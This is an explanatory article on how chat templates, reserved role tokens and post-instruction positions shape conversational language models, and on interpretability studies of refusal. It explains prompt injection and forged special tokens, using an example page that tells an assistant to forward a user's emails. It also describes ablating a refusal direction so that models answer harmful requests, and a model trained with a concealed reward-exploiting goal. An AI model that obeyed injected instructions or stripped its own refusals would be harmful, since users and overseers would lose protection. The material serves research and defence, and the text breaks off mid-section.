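# How chat templates and role tokens organize computation in conversational language models

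## What does a chat model receive when someone sends it a message?

A chat model is a language model trained further to hold conversations. Like the original model, it takes in a sequence of tokens (words, pieces of words and punctuation marks, each with a number in a fixed vocabulary) and computes how likely each token in the vocabulary is to come next. The user's question, the developer's instructions and the model's own earlier replies all arrive in the same sequence. A fixed format, called the chat template, puts markers around each message to show whose it is.

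Researchers can tell that a model is about to refuse from its internal vectors at the few markers just before the reply, and attackers who forge markers can get a model to act on text it should have ignored. Most of the evidence comes from open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, because outsiders cannot see the vectors inside a model that a company runs behind an interface.

### One conversation, 26 tokens

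An application keeps a conversation as a list of messages. Each message has a role, which names the speaker, and content, which holds the words. Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, the guide to a widely used open-source library, explains that the template turns this list into a single sequence. In practice, the template is a short script that developers publish with the model.

Suppose a developer has written the system message "You are a helpful assistant" and a user asks "What is France's capital?" The template for Llama 3, a family of open-weight models from 2024, turns these two messages into 26 tokens. Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* documents the template, and Raschka's *llama-3.2-from-scratch / tokenizer.py* implements it in code, with the number of every marker.

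| Position | Token | Type |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | start-of-text marker | reserved, no. 128000 |
| 2 | marker that opens a header | reserved, no. 128006 |
| 3 | the word "system" | ordinary |
| 4 | marker that closes a header | reserved, no. 128007 |
| 5 | blank line | ordinary |
| 6–10 | You / are / a / helpful / assistant | ordinary |
| 11 | end-of-turn marker | reserved, no. 128009 |
| 12 | marker that opens a header | reserved |
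| 13 | the word "user" | ordinary |
| 14 | marker that closes a header | reserved |
| 15 | blank line | ordinary |
| 16–20 | What / is / France / 's / capital | ordinary |
| **21** | **?** | ordinary: **last instruction position** |
| 22 | end-of-turn marker | reserved: 1st post-instruction token |
| 23 | marker that opens a header | reserved: 2nd post-instruction token |
| 24 | the word "assistant" | ordinary: 3rd post-instruction token |
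| 25 | marker that closes a header | reserved: 4th post-instruction token |
| **26** | **blank line** | ordinary: 5th post-instruction token, **final prompt position** |

Only six of the 26 tokens come from the user's message. The last of them is the question mark at position 21, which is therefore called the last instruction position. Positions 22 to 26 hold all the template tokens after the instruction. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) call these the post-instruction tokens in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, while Leong, Yin and colleagues (2025) call them the template region in *Why Safeguarded Ships Run Aground?*. The computation at position 26, the final prompt position, produces the first token of the reply. Some papers number these positions from the end, so that position 26 is −1 and the end-of-turn marker at position 22 is −5.

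The last four tokens mark the start of the assistant's message, which the model has yet to write. Hugging Face warns that without them, a model may continue the user's message instead of answering it. This can happen because the model only continues the sequence it is given. With these tokens in place, Llama 3 generates its answer one token at a time and ends it with the same end-of-turn marker used for every other message. If the user writes again, the application adds the reply and the new message to the sequence, including their markers, and runs the model on the longer sequence.

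A template can also add or remove text, so the model's input is not an exact transcript of the conversation, even apart from the markers. The Qwen 2.5 models, from the Chinese company Alibaba, have a default system message that gives the model's name and maker, while Qwen 3 has none, according to Hugging Face's *The 4 Things Qwen-3’s Chat Template Teaches Us* (2025). Qwen 3 can write out its reasoning before it answers, and its template keeps that reasoning only for replies after the user's latest message and removes the rest.

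Other model families mark the same roles with quite different tokens, so *The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026), a study of how models respond to errors under different role labels, records the opening and closing markers for each model it tests. In Qwen's format, a message opens with one marker and the role name, and no marker closes the header. Google's Gemma models use the role name "model" where Llama uses "assistant". Llama 2 has no assistant header, just a tag that closes the user's text. Whoever does the chat training chooses the template, so Mistral-7B-Instruct and Zephyr-7B have different templates even though they come from the same base model. The term "post-instruction tokens" therefore refers to a position in the sequence, and the tokens in that position vary with the template. Each model's template has to be matched exactly, including the spaces, and Hugging Face says that the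 wrong markers make such models perform drastically worse.

### How markers got numbers of their own

A base model, which has had only its initial, general training on text, has no prompt format, as Hugging Face's *Welcome Llama 3* points out. It continues whatever text it gets. To hold a conversation with one, people wrote the start of a transcript, with "User:" before the question and "Assistant:" on the last line, and let the model continue. This works fairly well, presumably because training text contains plenty of dialogue in that form. But "Assistant:" is ordinary text that a user can also type, and a model that has finished its answer may go on to write the user's next line.

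Chat training turned this convention into a fixed format, at first with markers that were still partly plain text. PyTorch's *Fine-Tuning Llama3 with Chat Data* shows how the markers changed between Llama 2 and Llama 3. In Llama 2, a user's message opens with the tag `[INST]`. The tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, treats this tag like any other text and splits it into three tokens, one for each bracket and one for the letters. Only the markers for the beginning and end of a sequence have dedicated token IDs. In Llama 3, the markers for headers and turns also have dedicated IDs.

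A token with a number set aside in this way is called a special token, or reserved token. The number selects a row in a table of learned vectors, and that row enters the model's first layer. A reserved marker's vector is used only for that marker, whereas the vector for an opening bracket is used for code, footnotes and any other text with brackets. According to PyTorch, the extra special tokens in the Llama 3 base model are untrained, so whatever their vectors contribute in the chat model comes from later training.

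Even Llama 3's template mixes reserved tokens with ordinary text. In Raschka's code, the tokenizer handles the role name and the blank line as ordinary text, so only three of the five tokens before the reply are reserved. The template has no dedicated "assistant" token, and the word works as a role label because it sits between two reserved markers.

### One string, two encodings

A reserved marker is written as a short string of letters and punctuation, which a user or the author of a web page can also type. The tokenizer can either recognise the string and emit the single reserved token, or treat it as text and split it into ordinary tokens. Willison (2024), in *SQL injection-like attack on LLMs with special tokens*, gives an example from Microsoft's Phi-3-mini, where the string that opens an assistant message becomes either the single token 32001 or the six tokens 529, 29989, 465, 22137,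 29989 and 29958. *Same Bytes, Different Authority* (Zhan, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes the same behaviour in Qwen 3, where the twelve-character marker that opens a message becomes either one reserved token or six ordinary ones.

Both encodings decode to the same text, so the request and the server's log look the same whichever one the model received.

The tokenizer runs on the server, so whoever operates the server decides whether a marker typed into a message is encoded as a reserved token or as ordinary text. Since August 2023, Hugging Face's library has had an option that breaks special tokens in the input into ordinary pieces, but the operator has to know about it, and defaults differ between programs. Raschka's code encodes the content of messages with no special tokens allowed and inserts the markers itself. Zhan and colleagues report that vLLM, a common program for serving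 models, passes a marker inside a tool's output to the model as the reserved token. Willison relays a comparison by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy to SQL injection, an attack in which text from a web form runs as a database command. The comparison fits the software side well, but it doesn't address how much a model's behaviour depends on the reserved token and how much on the marker's spelling, which a model can also recognise.

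### Roles and the authority they should carry

Nearly all templates use three roles: system for directions on how the model should act, user for the person's messages, and assistant for the model's replies. Newer models add a reasoning role for text the model writes for itself before it answers, and a tool role for the results when it runs a search, opens a web page or calls a program.

Each role indicates a degree of authority as well as a speaker. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) describes how a model is meant to treat each one. System text outranks user text. User text comes from outside and may be hostile, but it calls for a response. The model should treat tool output as information and never as instructions. This ordering, with system first, user second and tool output last, is called the instruction hierarchy, an idea that Ye and colleagues credit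 to a 2024 paper by Wallace and colleagues.

Suppose a system message limits an assistant to questions about cooking. The user asks for a recipe from a certain website, and the page contains an instruction for the assistant to forward the user's emails. Under the hierarchy, the assistant should stick to cooking whatever the user says, answer the recipe request, and treat the instruction about emails only as part of the page's content. Prompt injection occurs when a model treats text from a low-authority source as an instruction from a higher one, as it would if it followed the instruction on that page.

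The assistant and reasoning roles are harder to rank by authority, because only the model should write in them. Their text is the model's own earlier output, and the model should build on it by continuing the reply and acting on the conclusions of the reasoning. In effect, this gives both roles considerable authority, so attackers have a reason to imitate them.

Nothing in the template enforces any of this, whereas an operating system can deny a program access to a file. In the example above, positions 3 and 13 hold the ordinary words "system" and "user", and the system message takes priority over the user message only to the extent that training has made the model behave that way.

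### What each position can hold

A model processes the 26 tokens through a stack of layers (32 of them in the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3). At each layer it holds one vector per position, the hidden state or activation, which makes 832 vectors for this short prompt. A hidden state starts out as the token's learned vector, and every layer adds to it:

$$h_i^{(l)} = h_i^{(l-1)} + a_i^{(l)} + m_i^{(l)}$$

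Here $h_i^{(l)}$ is the hidden state at position $i$ after layer $l$. The term $m$ comes from a small network that works on each position separately. The term $a$ comes from attention, the only operation that moves information between positions. In chat models of this type, attention is causal, which means that a mask sets the weight on every later position to zero and position $i$ can draw only on positions 1 to $i$. Since the starting vector depends only on token $i$, and no layer adds information from later positions, the hidden state at position $i$ can depend only on tokens 1 to $i$, however many layers there are.

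So positions 1 to 15 have the same hidden states whatever the user asks. The header that announces the user's turn can hold information that a user is about to speak, and something about the system message, but nothing about the question. Positions 22 to 26 come after the question and can hold information about it, which is why Leong and colleagues restrict their analysis to the markers after the instruction. In a longer conversation, the header of the second question comes after the first question, so it can hold information about the first.

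At the question mark in position 21, the model already has access to the user's whole text. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang et al., 2025) is built on comparing this position with the final prompt position. Both have access to the full instruction, but only the final position also has access to the post-instruction tokens. Position 21 cannot contain the information that the message is over, because the sequence up to that point would have been the same if the user had gone on to a second sentence. The end-of-turn marker at position 22 is the first token to show that the message has ended.

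The post-instruction tokens are also convenient to study because the same five tokens follow every question. If the hidden state at position 26 differs between two prompts with the same system message, the difference must come from what the users wrote. At position 21, part of the difference may simply be that one message ended in a question mark and the other in a full stop. Causal attention only limits what a position can hold, so experiments are needed to find out what a model actually stores there.

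### Reading hidden states and changing them

A **linear probe** is a simple classifier trained to read some property from hidden states. Ye and colleagues wrapped passages of ordinary web text in the markers of five different roles, then trained a probe to identify the surrounding role from a single token's hidden state. Each passage had the same words under all five roles, so the probe could not rely on differences in content, such as users asking questions and assistants answering them. A successful probe shows that the information is present in an easily readable form, but the model may not use it.

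**Steering** means adding a chosen vector to a model's hidden states while it runs and observing how its behaviour changes. Arditi and colleagues computed the average hidden state for harmful requests and subtracted the average for harmless ones. They added the resulting vector at one layer, at every position, while Gemma 7B processed a request for three benefits of yoga. The model normally lists the benefits, but with the vector added it refused, and its reply said yoga could be dangerous. They also tested the reverse operation, directional ablation, which removes the hidden state's component along that vector at every layer and position so that the model cannot represent that direction.

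**Activation patching** replaces a hidden state in one run with the hidden state from another. Leong and colleagues illustrate it with the prompts "How to make a bomb" and "How to read a book". The experimenter runs the model on the bomb prompt, overwrites the hidden state at one position with the one from the book prompt, and measures how far the probability of compliance moves:

$$\text{effect} = P(\text{comply} \mid \text{bomb, patched}) - P(\text{comply} \mid \text{bomb})$$

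A large effect means that the state at that position strongly influences whether the model complies or refuses. Leong and colleagues paired harmful and harmless instructions with the same number of tokens, so that each position in one run had a counterpart in the other.

Unlike probes and comparisons of averages or clusters, steering, ablation and patching give causal evidence, because the experimenter changes the hidden state, keeps the prompt fixed and observes the output. However, a steering vector can push a model into a state that no real prompt would produce, so a change in behaviour does not prove that the model normally works that way. Patching is better in this respect because both states come from real runs, but its result applies only to the pair of prompts tested. Even when the effect at position 26 is strong, the model may have computed the result at position 21 and only copied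 it to position 26.

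## What does chat training teach a model to do at template tokens?

In the earlier example, the five template tokens at positions 22 to 26 sit between the user's question and the reply. They appear in every conversation the model trains on, more reliably than anything in the user's text. The model can therefore use any computation it learns to do there, such as summarizing what the reply will need, whatever the topic.

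Chat training also treats the two sides of a conversation differently. A base model learns by predicting the next token at every position, and the training loss, the error that training reduces, counts all of these predictions. Standard instruction training leaves the user's tokens out of the loss, as Ye and colleagues note. In symbols:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{t} m_{t+1} \log p(x_{t+1} \mid x_1, \ldots, x_t)$$

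Here $m_{t+1}$ is 1 if token $t+1$ belongs to the assistant's reply and 0 if it belongs to the user's message. At user positions such as 16, the word "What", the model's prediction of the next token doesn't count towards the loss. Training still changes how the model computes the hidden states there, but only to make them more useful to the reply tokens that attend to them. Position 26 is also trained on its own prediction, because it predicts the first token of the reply. Including the markers in the loss makes little difference, because the tokens that follow a user's message are always the same and easy to predict.

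### Roles as a way to separate objectives

The mask is one part of a broader proposal by Ye and colleagues that roles isolate competing objectives so that training can optimise each one independently. The hidden state at any position both supplies context for later positions and predicts the next token, and these two uses compete for room in the same vector. Once training stops scoring predictions inside the user's text, the hidden states there can specialise in comprehension and leave generation to those in the assistant's turn.

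They apply the same reasoning to the other roles. An answer should be clear and concise, while reasoning should be free to try dead ends and backtrack. If both are in the assistant's text, rewarding short, correct answers also discourages exploration. A separate reasoning role removes this conflict. Likewise, the boundary between user and tool separates instructions from data. On this view, role confusion is a failure of the isolation between roles.

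No experiment in the paper tests this proposal. Ye and colleagues added the section after the conference version and argue from examples. They say engineers added roles as needs arose, without an overall plan, so a role's "purpose" can only mean a function it turned out to serve. The claim about comprehension also has to account for the model's initial training, which scored predictions at every position. Masking removes the pressure to keep predicting users' words, but it doesn't erase the ability. One test would be to compare how well a base model and its chat version predict the next word in users' messages. Worse predictions from the chat version would fit the proposal, although ordinary forgetting could also cause them.

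### Comparing a chat model with its base

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, looked for what chat training had added to Gemma 2 2B, a small open-weight model. They used a crosscoder, which learns one dictionary of concepts, called latents, for the base and chat models together. It approximates each model's hidden state on the same text $x$ as a weighted sum of vectors from that dictionary:

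$$h^{\text{base}}(x) \approx \sum_j f_j(x)\, d_j^{\text{base}} + b^{\text{base}}, \qquad h^{\text{chat}}(x) \approx \sum_j f_j(x)\, d_j^{\text{chat}} + b^{\text{chat}}$$

The weight $f_j(x)$ measures how strongly latent $j$ fires, and it is zero for most latents at any given token. Both models share these weights, but each latent has one vector for the base model and another for the chat model. If the base vector is close to zero and the chat vector is not, the latent helps reconstruct only the chat model's activations, and the method labels it chat-only.

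The original crosscoder can wrongly label a latent chat-only because it penalises long vectors, which can shrink the latent's base vector to zero even when the base model represents the concept. Minder and colleagues found that most of the 3,176 latents it labelled chat-only were not specific to the chat model. They largely solved the problem by training a version that limits how many latents can be active at once instead of penalising long vectors.

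In the improved dictionary, 40% of the chat-only latents fire mainly on template tokens. The full chat-only set covers recognisable parts of a chat model's job. One latent reaches a peak activation of 57 on "When were you scared?" but only 16 on "When are people scared?", so it seems to detect questions about the model itself. Another fires when the user states something false, and several respond to different reasons for refusing.

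A count of where latents fire is only correlational, so Minder and colleagues also ran a patching experiment on 512 conversations. They took the base model's hidden states at layer 13, the middle of the network, and fed them into the remaining layers of the chat model. At template tokens alone, they used the chat model's own states:

$$h_{\text{template}}(x) = \begin{cases} h^{\text{chat}}(x) & \text{if the last token of } x \text{ is a template token} \\ h^{\text{base}}(x) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

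They used KL divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical, to measure how far this hybrid's next-token probabilities were from the chat model's. The divergence was 0.239 over full replies and 0.507 over tokens 2 to 10. They excluded the first token because it is predicted directly from the last template token, where the hybrid already has the chat model's state. Adding the more chat-specific half of the 3,176 top-ranked latents to the base model's states had cut the divergence in those early tokens by 50%. The hybrid reduced it by as much or slightly more.

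This is causal evidence that much of the difference between the two models at layer 13 is at a few recurring positions. It doesn't show that the computation starts there, because the chat model's first 13 layers may have copied results from the user's text to the markers. The base model may also have made little use of the markers. If they were untrained, as PyTorch reports for the extra special tokens in the Llama 3 base model, base states at those positions might not indicate that a reply is about to begin, and supplying that information could account for some of the improvement. A non-negligible part of the divergence remained, so chat training must also change what happens at other positions.

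The same experiment suggests why these tokens are a useful place for chat training to change the model. With base states at every position, the divergence was more than three times as large over the early reply tokens as over full replies. Chat training therefore has its largest effects just after the template ends, where the model determines what kind of reply it gives.

### Concepts that the assistant format activates

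Some of the computation that the template triggers is unrelated to the user's message. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) examines a model that other researchers had trained to have a hidden goal. Its training text included fictional documents about the biases of reward models, which score answers during chat training. According to these documents, reward models favoured, for example, recipes with chocolate and poems that ended with a verse about the poem itself. Further training made the model exploit such biases and penalised it for mentioning them.

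To look inside the model, Lindsey and colleagues trained a substitute network whose units, called features, often match recognisable concepts, as crosscoder latents do. They trained it only on general text, with no chat transcripts. In that text, one feature fired almost exclusively on passages about the fictional biases. The researchers then gave the model 100 short questions and statements, both with and without a format that labels the speakers "Human" and "Assistant". The feature fired on all 100 formatted prompts and on one unformatted prompt. Five related features each fired on between 19% and 100% of the formatted prompts and on at most 3% of the unformatted ones.

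The content is nearly the same in both conditions, so the format must activate the feature. But the comparison adds or removes the whole format, so it doesn't show whether the word "Assistant", the boundary between turns, or the combination is responsible.

Suppressing the bias features also changed the model's behaviour, which is causal evidence that they contribute to it. The probability of a self-referential verse after a one-line poem fell from about 48% to about 12%. Two more habits from the fictional list appeared after a list of law schools, and both became rarer. The share of continuations that told the user to call 911 fell from 42% to 6%, and the share that encouraged voting fell from 56% to 0%. The chocolate habit depended mostly on features for recipes and herbs, although suppressing the bias features still changed the suggested soup ingredient from chocolate to vegetables. Chat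 training had therefore tied some behaviour to particular topics, and only part of it depended on features that the format activates.

Lindsey and colleagues found a more ordinary default in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial Anthropic model from 2024. When they asked which sport an invented person named Michael Batkin plays, the model output an apology for having no record of him. They traced the apology to a group of "can't answer" features, which receive input directly from features that fire on almost any conversation in the Human/Assistant format. The "can't answer" features seem to be active by default, and features for known names, such as Michael Jordan, suppress them. When the researchers activated the known-name features in the Batkin prompt, the model gave a seemingly random sport, sometimes chess.

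The intervention shows that the circuit can influence the answer, but the account is incomplete. The researchers had to use strengths well above the features' normal levels, and activating the "unknown name" features wasn't enough to make the model decline the Jordan question. Lindsey and colleagues also say that their tracing method gives satisfying insight on only about a quarter of the prompts they try, and they chose their published examples from the successes.

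### What the last token predicts about the reply

The last token before the reply has to carry information about that particular reply, as well as any default that can be the same in every conversation. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) measured one property of the reply, its emotional tone, in Claude Sonnet 4.5. To get a vector for each of 171 emotions, they had the model write stories about characters feeling that emotion, averaged its hidden states over those stories, and subtracted the average across emotions. They claim that the model represents these concepts and that the representations affect its output, but not that it feels anything.

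The researchers read the vectors at the colon after "Assistant", the final prompt position in their format. Eight of their test prompts expressed one emotion and called for a reply with another. In one, the user had just put their entire retirement savings into a new cryptocurrency, and the reply began with concern. Across these prompts, readings at the colon correlated at only 0.11 with readings at a full stop near the end of the user's message. The researchers then measured the vectors over the first 20 sampled tokens of each reply. These measurements correlated at 0.87 with readings at the colon and 0.59 with readings at the full stop.

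So the colon carries information about the reply beyond the user's tone. But this evidence comes from only eight prompts, and the colon is closer to the reply than the full stop is, which could raise its correlation regardless of which token is there. The "loving" vector also rose at the colon in all eight cases, so some of the match may come from a tone that all the replies share.

A more tightly controlled pair of prompts differed by a single digit. In both, a user reports feeling great after taking Tylenol and asks for help getting more, but the dose is 1,000 mg in one and a life-threatening 8,000 mg in the other. Early layers showed no clear difference at the digit. In late layers, the "terrified" vector was markedly more active at the colon for the dangerous dose. By then the model had evidently combined the number with the rest of the message, and the result was available where the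 reply begins.

These readings are correlational. Sofroniew and colleagues did show that emotion vectors can affect behaviour. They added a vector to the tokens describing an activity and asked the model which of two activities it preferred. The "blissful" vector raised an activity's score by 212 points on an Elo scale, which ranks items from paired comparisons, and the "hostile" vector lowered it by 303. But those tokens were part of the question. Showing that emotion vectors at the colon also affect behaviour would require changing them only there and checking whether the tone of the reply changed.

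### The assistant's persona

A chat model also replies as a particular character, helpful and measured, with an identity as an AI. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, looked for this persona in Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They asked each model to play 275 characters, such as a consultant, a pirate and a ghost, and to answer the same 240 questions as each one. They averaged the hidden states over the reply tokens, and subtracted the mean for fully played characters from the mean for the model's normal replies:

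$$a = \bar{h}_{\text{default}} - \frac{1}{R}\sum_{r=1}^{R} \bar{h}_r$$

Here $\bar{h}_r$ is the average for character $r$, and $R$ is the number of characters left after discarding weak performances. The result, the Assistant Axis, measures how close a reply is to the model's usual persona.

Steering along the axis gives causal evidence. When Lu and colleagues pushed the models away from the assistant end, the models took on other identities more readily. Qwen, told to act as an economist and asked where it came from, said it was born in São Paulo. Pushing towards the assistant end made the models less likely to give harmful answers when a prompt assigned them a harmful character. Without steering, such prompts succeeded in 65% to 89% of attempts. A gentler intervention, which acts only when a hidden state falls below a set level on the axis, reduced harmful answers by nearly 60% in Qwen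 and Llama without hurting performance on four standard tests.

Lu and colleagues took the axis from reply tokens and steered at every position, so they did not show that the header sets the persona. The header may start the model off as the assistant, but their results on longer conversations suggest that it can't set the persona alone. The same header precedes every reply, yet the models moved away from the assistant end of the axis in conversations about emotional troubles or the nature of AI and stayed near it when helping with code. The content of the user's latest message explained 53% to 77% of the variance in where the next reply fell on the axis.

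### Would any delimiter do?

A simpler explanation could account for much of this. Punctuation and line breaks mark the ends of units of text, and a language model may store summaries there even without chat training. Template tokens would then hold summaries for the same reason that full stops do, because they are delimiters, and they happen to come just before the reply.

Lindsey and colleagues cite earlier observations of this kind, in which attention heads that determine sentiment often rely on information stored at commas, and the timing of news events is stored at the full stop after a headline. Their own clearest example is a rhyming couplet. Claude 3.5 Haiku received the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" and ended the next line with "starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model began the second line. When the researchers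 suppressed these features and added one for "green", the final word changed only if they intervened at the line break. They found planned words in about half of the poems they examined.

The couplet contains no role marker, so it shows that a model can prepare later text at an ordinary delimiter. But Claude 3.5 Haiku had already been through chat training, so the example doesn't show whether its base model would do the same.

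The emotion readings fit the simpler explanation well, because a base model that continues a transcript must also predict the next speaker's tone, and the label before the speech is a natural place to do it. The "harmful request" features that Lindsey and colleagues often saw on the line breaks between a request and the word "Assistant" also fit this explanation well. Those features bear on whether a model's refusal can be read at those line breaks.

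Summarization explains the hidden-goal model less well. A summary of a short everyday question would not need to include the biases of reward models, and the feature for those biases almost never fired without the chat format. Chat training must have connected the concept to the format. The default "can't answer" features also suggest that training creates such connections, because they receive input from the conversational format before anything in the question gives a reason to decline.

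Comparisons with base models suggest that chat training often draws on concepts the model already has. Lu and colleagues ran the chat model's role-play replies through the Gemma 2 27B base model and found that the characters differed along nearly the same main dimensions as in the chat model. They also steered the base versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B along the chat models' assistant axis while the models completed openings such as "My job is to". When steered towards the assistant end, the models described more therapists and consultants and fewer people with a spiritual purpose. Most of the assistant persona therefore seems to come from human characters in the original training text, and chat training adds associations such as being an AI.

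The 40% figure from Minder and colleagues is compatible with this. Some of the chat-only latents on template tokens may be concepts the base model already had that now activate at different tokens, because the crosscoder can't separate these from concepts that chat training created. They also studied only the middle layer of a small model. A sharper comparison would be to give a base model and its chat version the same transcripts with plain-text speaker names, which both can process, and patch the activations at the delimiters in each. If the base model's predictions depended just as heavily on those positions, chat training would mainly have changed what information the delimiters carry. If they depended less on them, chat training would also have taught the model to route information through the delimiters.

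## Is refusal read out at the tokens just before the reply?

When chat models refuse, they usually do so in their first few words. Llama 3 and Gemma tend to open a refusal with "I cannot", while Qwen opens with "I'm sorry" or "As an AI". Arditi and colleagues therefore estimated how likely a model was to refuse from the probability of one or two tokens that commonly begin its refusals, such as "I". The final prompt position, number 26 in the earlier example, produces the first token of the reply, so by the last layer it must hold some sign of the coming refusal.

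It is less clear where the final position gets this information. Attention lets it read the user's words directly at positions 16 to 21. It can also read the template tokens at positions 22 to 25, which come after the user's words and may already encode whether to refuse. If models rely mostly on the template tokens, their safety depends on a few positions that contain the same tokens in every conversation, and anything that disturbs the hidden states there could turn refusal off.

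### A direction that controls refusal

Arditi and colleagues studied 13 open-weight chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3 families. They ran each model on 128 harmful requests, such as one for a guide to cheating in online exams, and on 128 harmless ones, such as one for two benefits of going to college. They then took the difference of averages at every layer $l$ and every post-instruction position $i$:

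$$r_i^{(l)} = \frac{1}{128}\sum_{x \,\in\, \text{harmful}} h_i^{(l)}(x) \;-\; \frac{1}{128}\sum_{x \,\in\, \text{harmless}} h_i^{(l)}(x)$$

Averaging removes most of what is specific to a single request, and the subtraction removes what the two sets share. The resulting vector is a candidate refusal direction. Llama 3 8B has five post-instruction positions and 32 layers, which gives 160 candidates.

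They looked only at post-instruction tokens because they wanted to see how the model prepares its response. In *COSMIC*, Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025) give another reason to use these positions: the hidden states there pick up less of the request's subject matter.

Arditi and colleagues chose among the candidates using 32 new harmful requests and 32 new harmless ones. Of the vectors that met three conditions, they picked the one whose removal most reduced the model's refusals of harmful requests. Adding the vector had to make the model refuse harmless requests, and removing it had to leave the model's predictions on harmless requests almost unchanged. The vector also had to come from the first 80% of the layers, because one from the last few might just represent the word "I".

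With $\hat{r}$ as the chosen vector scaled to length 1, the removal step, directional ablation, is:

$$h' = h - \hat{r}\,(\hat{r}^{\top} h)$$

The term in brackets measures how far the hidden state points along the refusal direction. The unmodified models refused nearly all of 100 harmful test requests. Removing the direction reduced refusals, and the models wrote unsafe answers. Adding the vector made the models refuse harmless requests, as in the yoga example.

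The researchers also built the removal into the models' weights, which is mathematically equivalent, and tested some of the models on another 159 harmful requests. Qwen 7B complied with 79.2% of them, up from 7.0%. With its default system message, Llama 2 7B complied with 22.6%, up from none. Without a system message, it complied with 79.9%. Llama 2's default message tells the model to avoid harmful content, but the wording alone doesn't explain the difference, since the modified Qwen 7B still complied with 75.5% of the requests under the same message. Llama 2 can evidently decline many requests without this direction if a system message tells it to. Scores on general tests of knowledge and mathematics mostly stayed the same, so general damage to the models doesn't explain the increased compliance.

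These experiments show that refusal depends heavily on one direction, but they don't show where in the prompt that direction matters. The researchers extracted the direction from post-instruction tokens but removed it at every position, including the user's text and the reply. Removal would work just as well if a model computed refusal at the user's last word and only carried the result forward.

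The best vector came from the final prompt position in nine of the 13 models, the end-of-turn marker in both Llama 3 models and Yi 6B, and the role name "model" in Gemma 2B. We also can't conclude from this that refusal is read out just before the reply, because the search never included the user's own tokens, and a vector from there might have worked just as well.

Zhao and colleagues added the refusal direction to Qwen2 7B only at the tokens of the user's request, and it had almost no effect. They had to steer the later tokens as well to change the output. This suggests that the direction acts late in the prompt. However, the prompts in this test ended with an added question about whether the request could cause harm, so the later tokens included that question as well as the template.

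### Later models

Siu and colleagues repeated the extraction on eight models, including the newer Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2. They again took candidate vectors from the last five post-instruction positions, but chose among them by comparing hidden states instead of looking for refusal phrases. They scored each candidate by how well adding it made the model's state on harmless requests resemble its usual state on harmful ones, and how well removing it did the reverse.

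Removing the chosen direction made Llama 3.1 70B comply with about 85% of harmful requests and Qwen 2.5 72B with about 88%. Gemma 2 9B complied with only about 47%, and Gemma 2 27B with none. The original selection procedure had failed to select any direction for Gemma 2 27B. A more limited removal, which acts at one layer and leaves in the amount of the direction that harmless requests normally produce, raised Gemma 2 9B's compliance to 78%.

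So the method carries over to most of these models, but how well it works depends on the model and on what "removing" means. Siu and colleagues also applied their changes across all positions, so their results don't settle whether refusal is read out at the tokens just before the reply. The newest models they tested date from 2024, and the result may not hold for the much larger commercial systems of 2026.

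### Where the final token looks

Leong and colleagues tested the location more directly. They suspected that safety training teaches models a shortcut, in which the model judges a request from information gathered at the template tokens. They studied Gemma 2 2B and 9B, Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B, Llama 3.2 3B and Mistral 7B.

Their length-matched pairs of harmful and harmless requests also matter for measuring attention, because a longer request could draw more total attention just by having more tokens. They built a separate set of pairs for each model because tokenizers split text differently.

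Each layer contains several attention heads, and each head at the final prompt position distributes a total weight of 1 over the positions it can read. The researchers added up the weight that fell on a region $R$, either the instruction or the template, and averaged the sum over all prompts of one kind. The attention shift is the difference between the two kinds:

$$\delta_R = \alpha_R^{\text{harmful}} - \alpha_R^{\text{harmless}}, \qquad \alpha_R = \text{average over prompts of } \sum_{i \in R} A_{T,i}$$

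Here $A_{T,i}$ is the weight that the final position $T$ gives to position $i$. The numbers below are invented to show how the measure works for one head.

| Region | Harmless requests | Harmful requests | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the instruction | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Instruction | 0.60 | 0.35 | −0.25 |
| Template | 0.30 | 0.55 | +0.25 |

This imaginary head attends mostly to the user's words when the request is harmless and mostly to the template when it is harmful. In the real models, some heads shifted strongly towards the template on harmful requests, and far fewer shifted as strongly away from it. The pattern was reversed for attention to the instruction. In one head of Llama 3 8B, the final position attended to the noun "tea" in a harmless request but to the word "assistant" in the header when the request was harmful.

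The average shifts are much smaller than in the invented example, and they differ between models. In Llama 3 8B, the instruction lost 0.05 of the attention weight, and nearly all of it (0.045) went to the template. In Llama 2 7B, the instruction lost 0.178 and the template gained only 0.025. Most of the rest, 0.150, went to the first token of the prompt, where heads often place their weight when they have nothing to retrieve. Leong and colleagues treat this as a variant of the same shortcut, but it is weaker evidence for it, because Llama 2's final token attends less to the user's words on harmful requests without attending much more to the template.

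An earlier measurement appears to conflict with this finding. In Qwen 1.8B, Arditi and colleagues identified the eight heads that contribute most to the refusal direction at the final position, and found that these heads normally attend to the instruction. Both findings can be true, because the earlier one describes where heads attend on harmful requests, while the other describes how their attention changes between harmless and harmful ones. A head that attends mostly to the instruction can still shift some weight to the template. Qwen was also not among the six models. Still, in at least one model, the heads that write the refusal signal appear to read it largely from the user's words.

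### Swapping the instruction or the template

Attention weights show how much a head attends to a position, but not what information it takes from there or whether that information affects the answer. Leong and colleagues therefore used activation patching to compare the two regions.

A head reads a position by collecting a value vector computed from the hidden state there. The researchers ran a model on a harmful request and replaced the value vectors in one region with those from the matched harmless request. In the earlier example, they would replace the vectors at positions 16 to 21 to test the instruction, or 22 to 25 to test the template. They never replaced the vectors at the final position, because it produces the output they were measuring.

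They also needed a quick measure of whether the model was going to comply, since writing out full replies for every combination of heads would take too long. For this they used a linear probe on the last layer's hidden state at the final position. The probe gives a score $m$, which is high for harmless requests and low for harmful ones, and it separated the two with an average accuracy of 98.7% across models. The effect of a patch is the share of the gap between the two scores that it closes:

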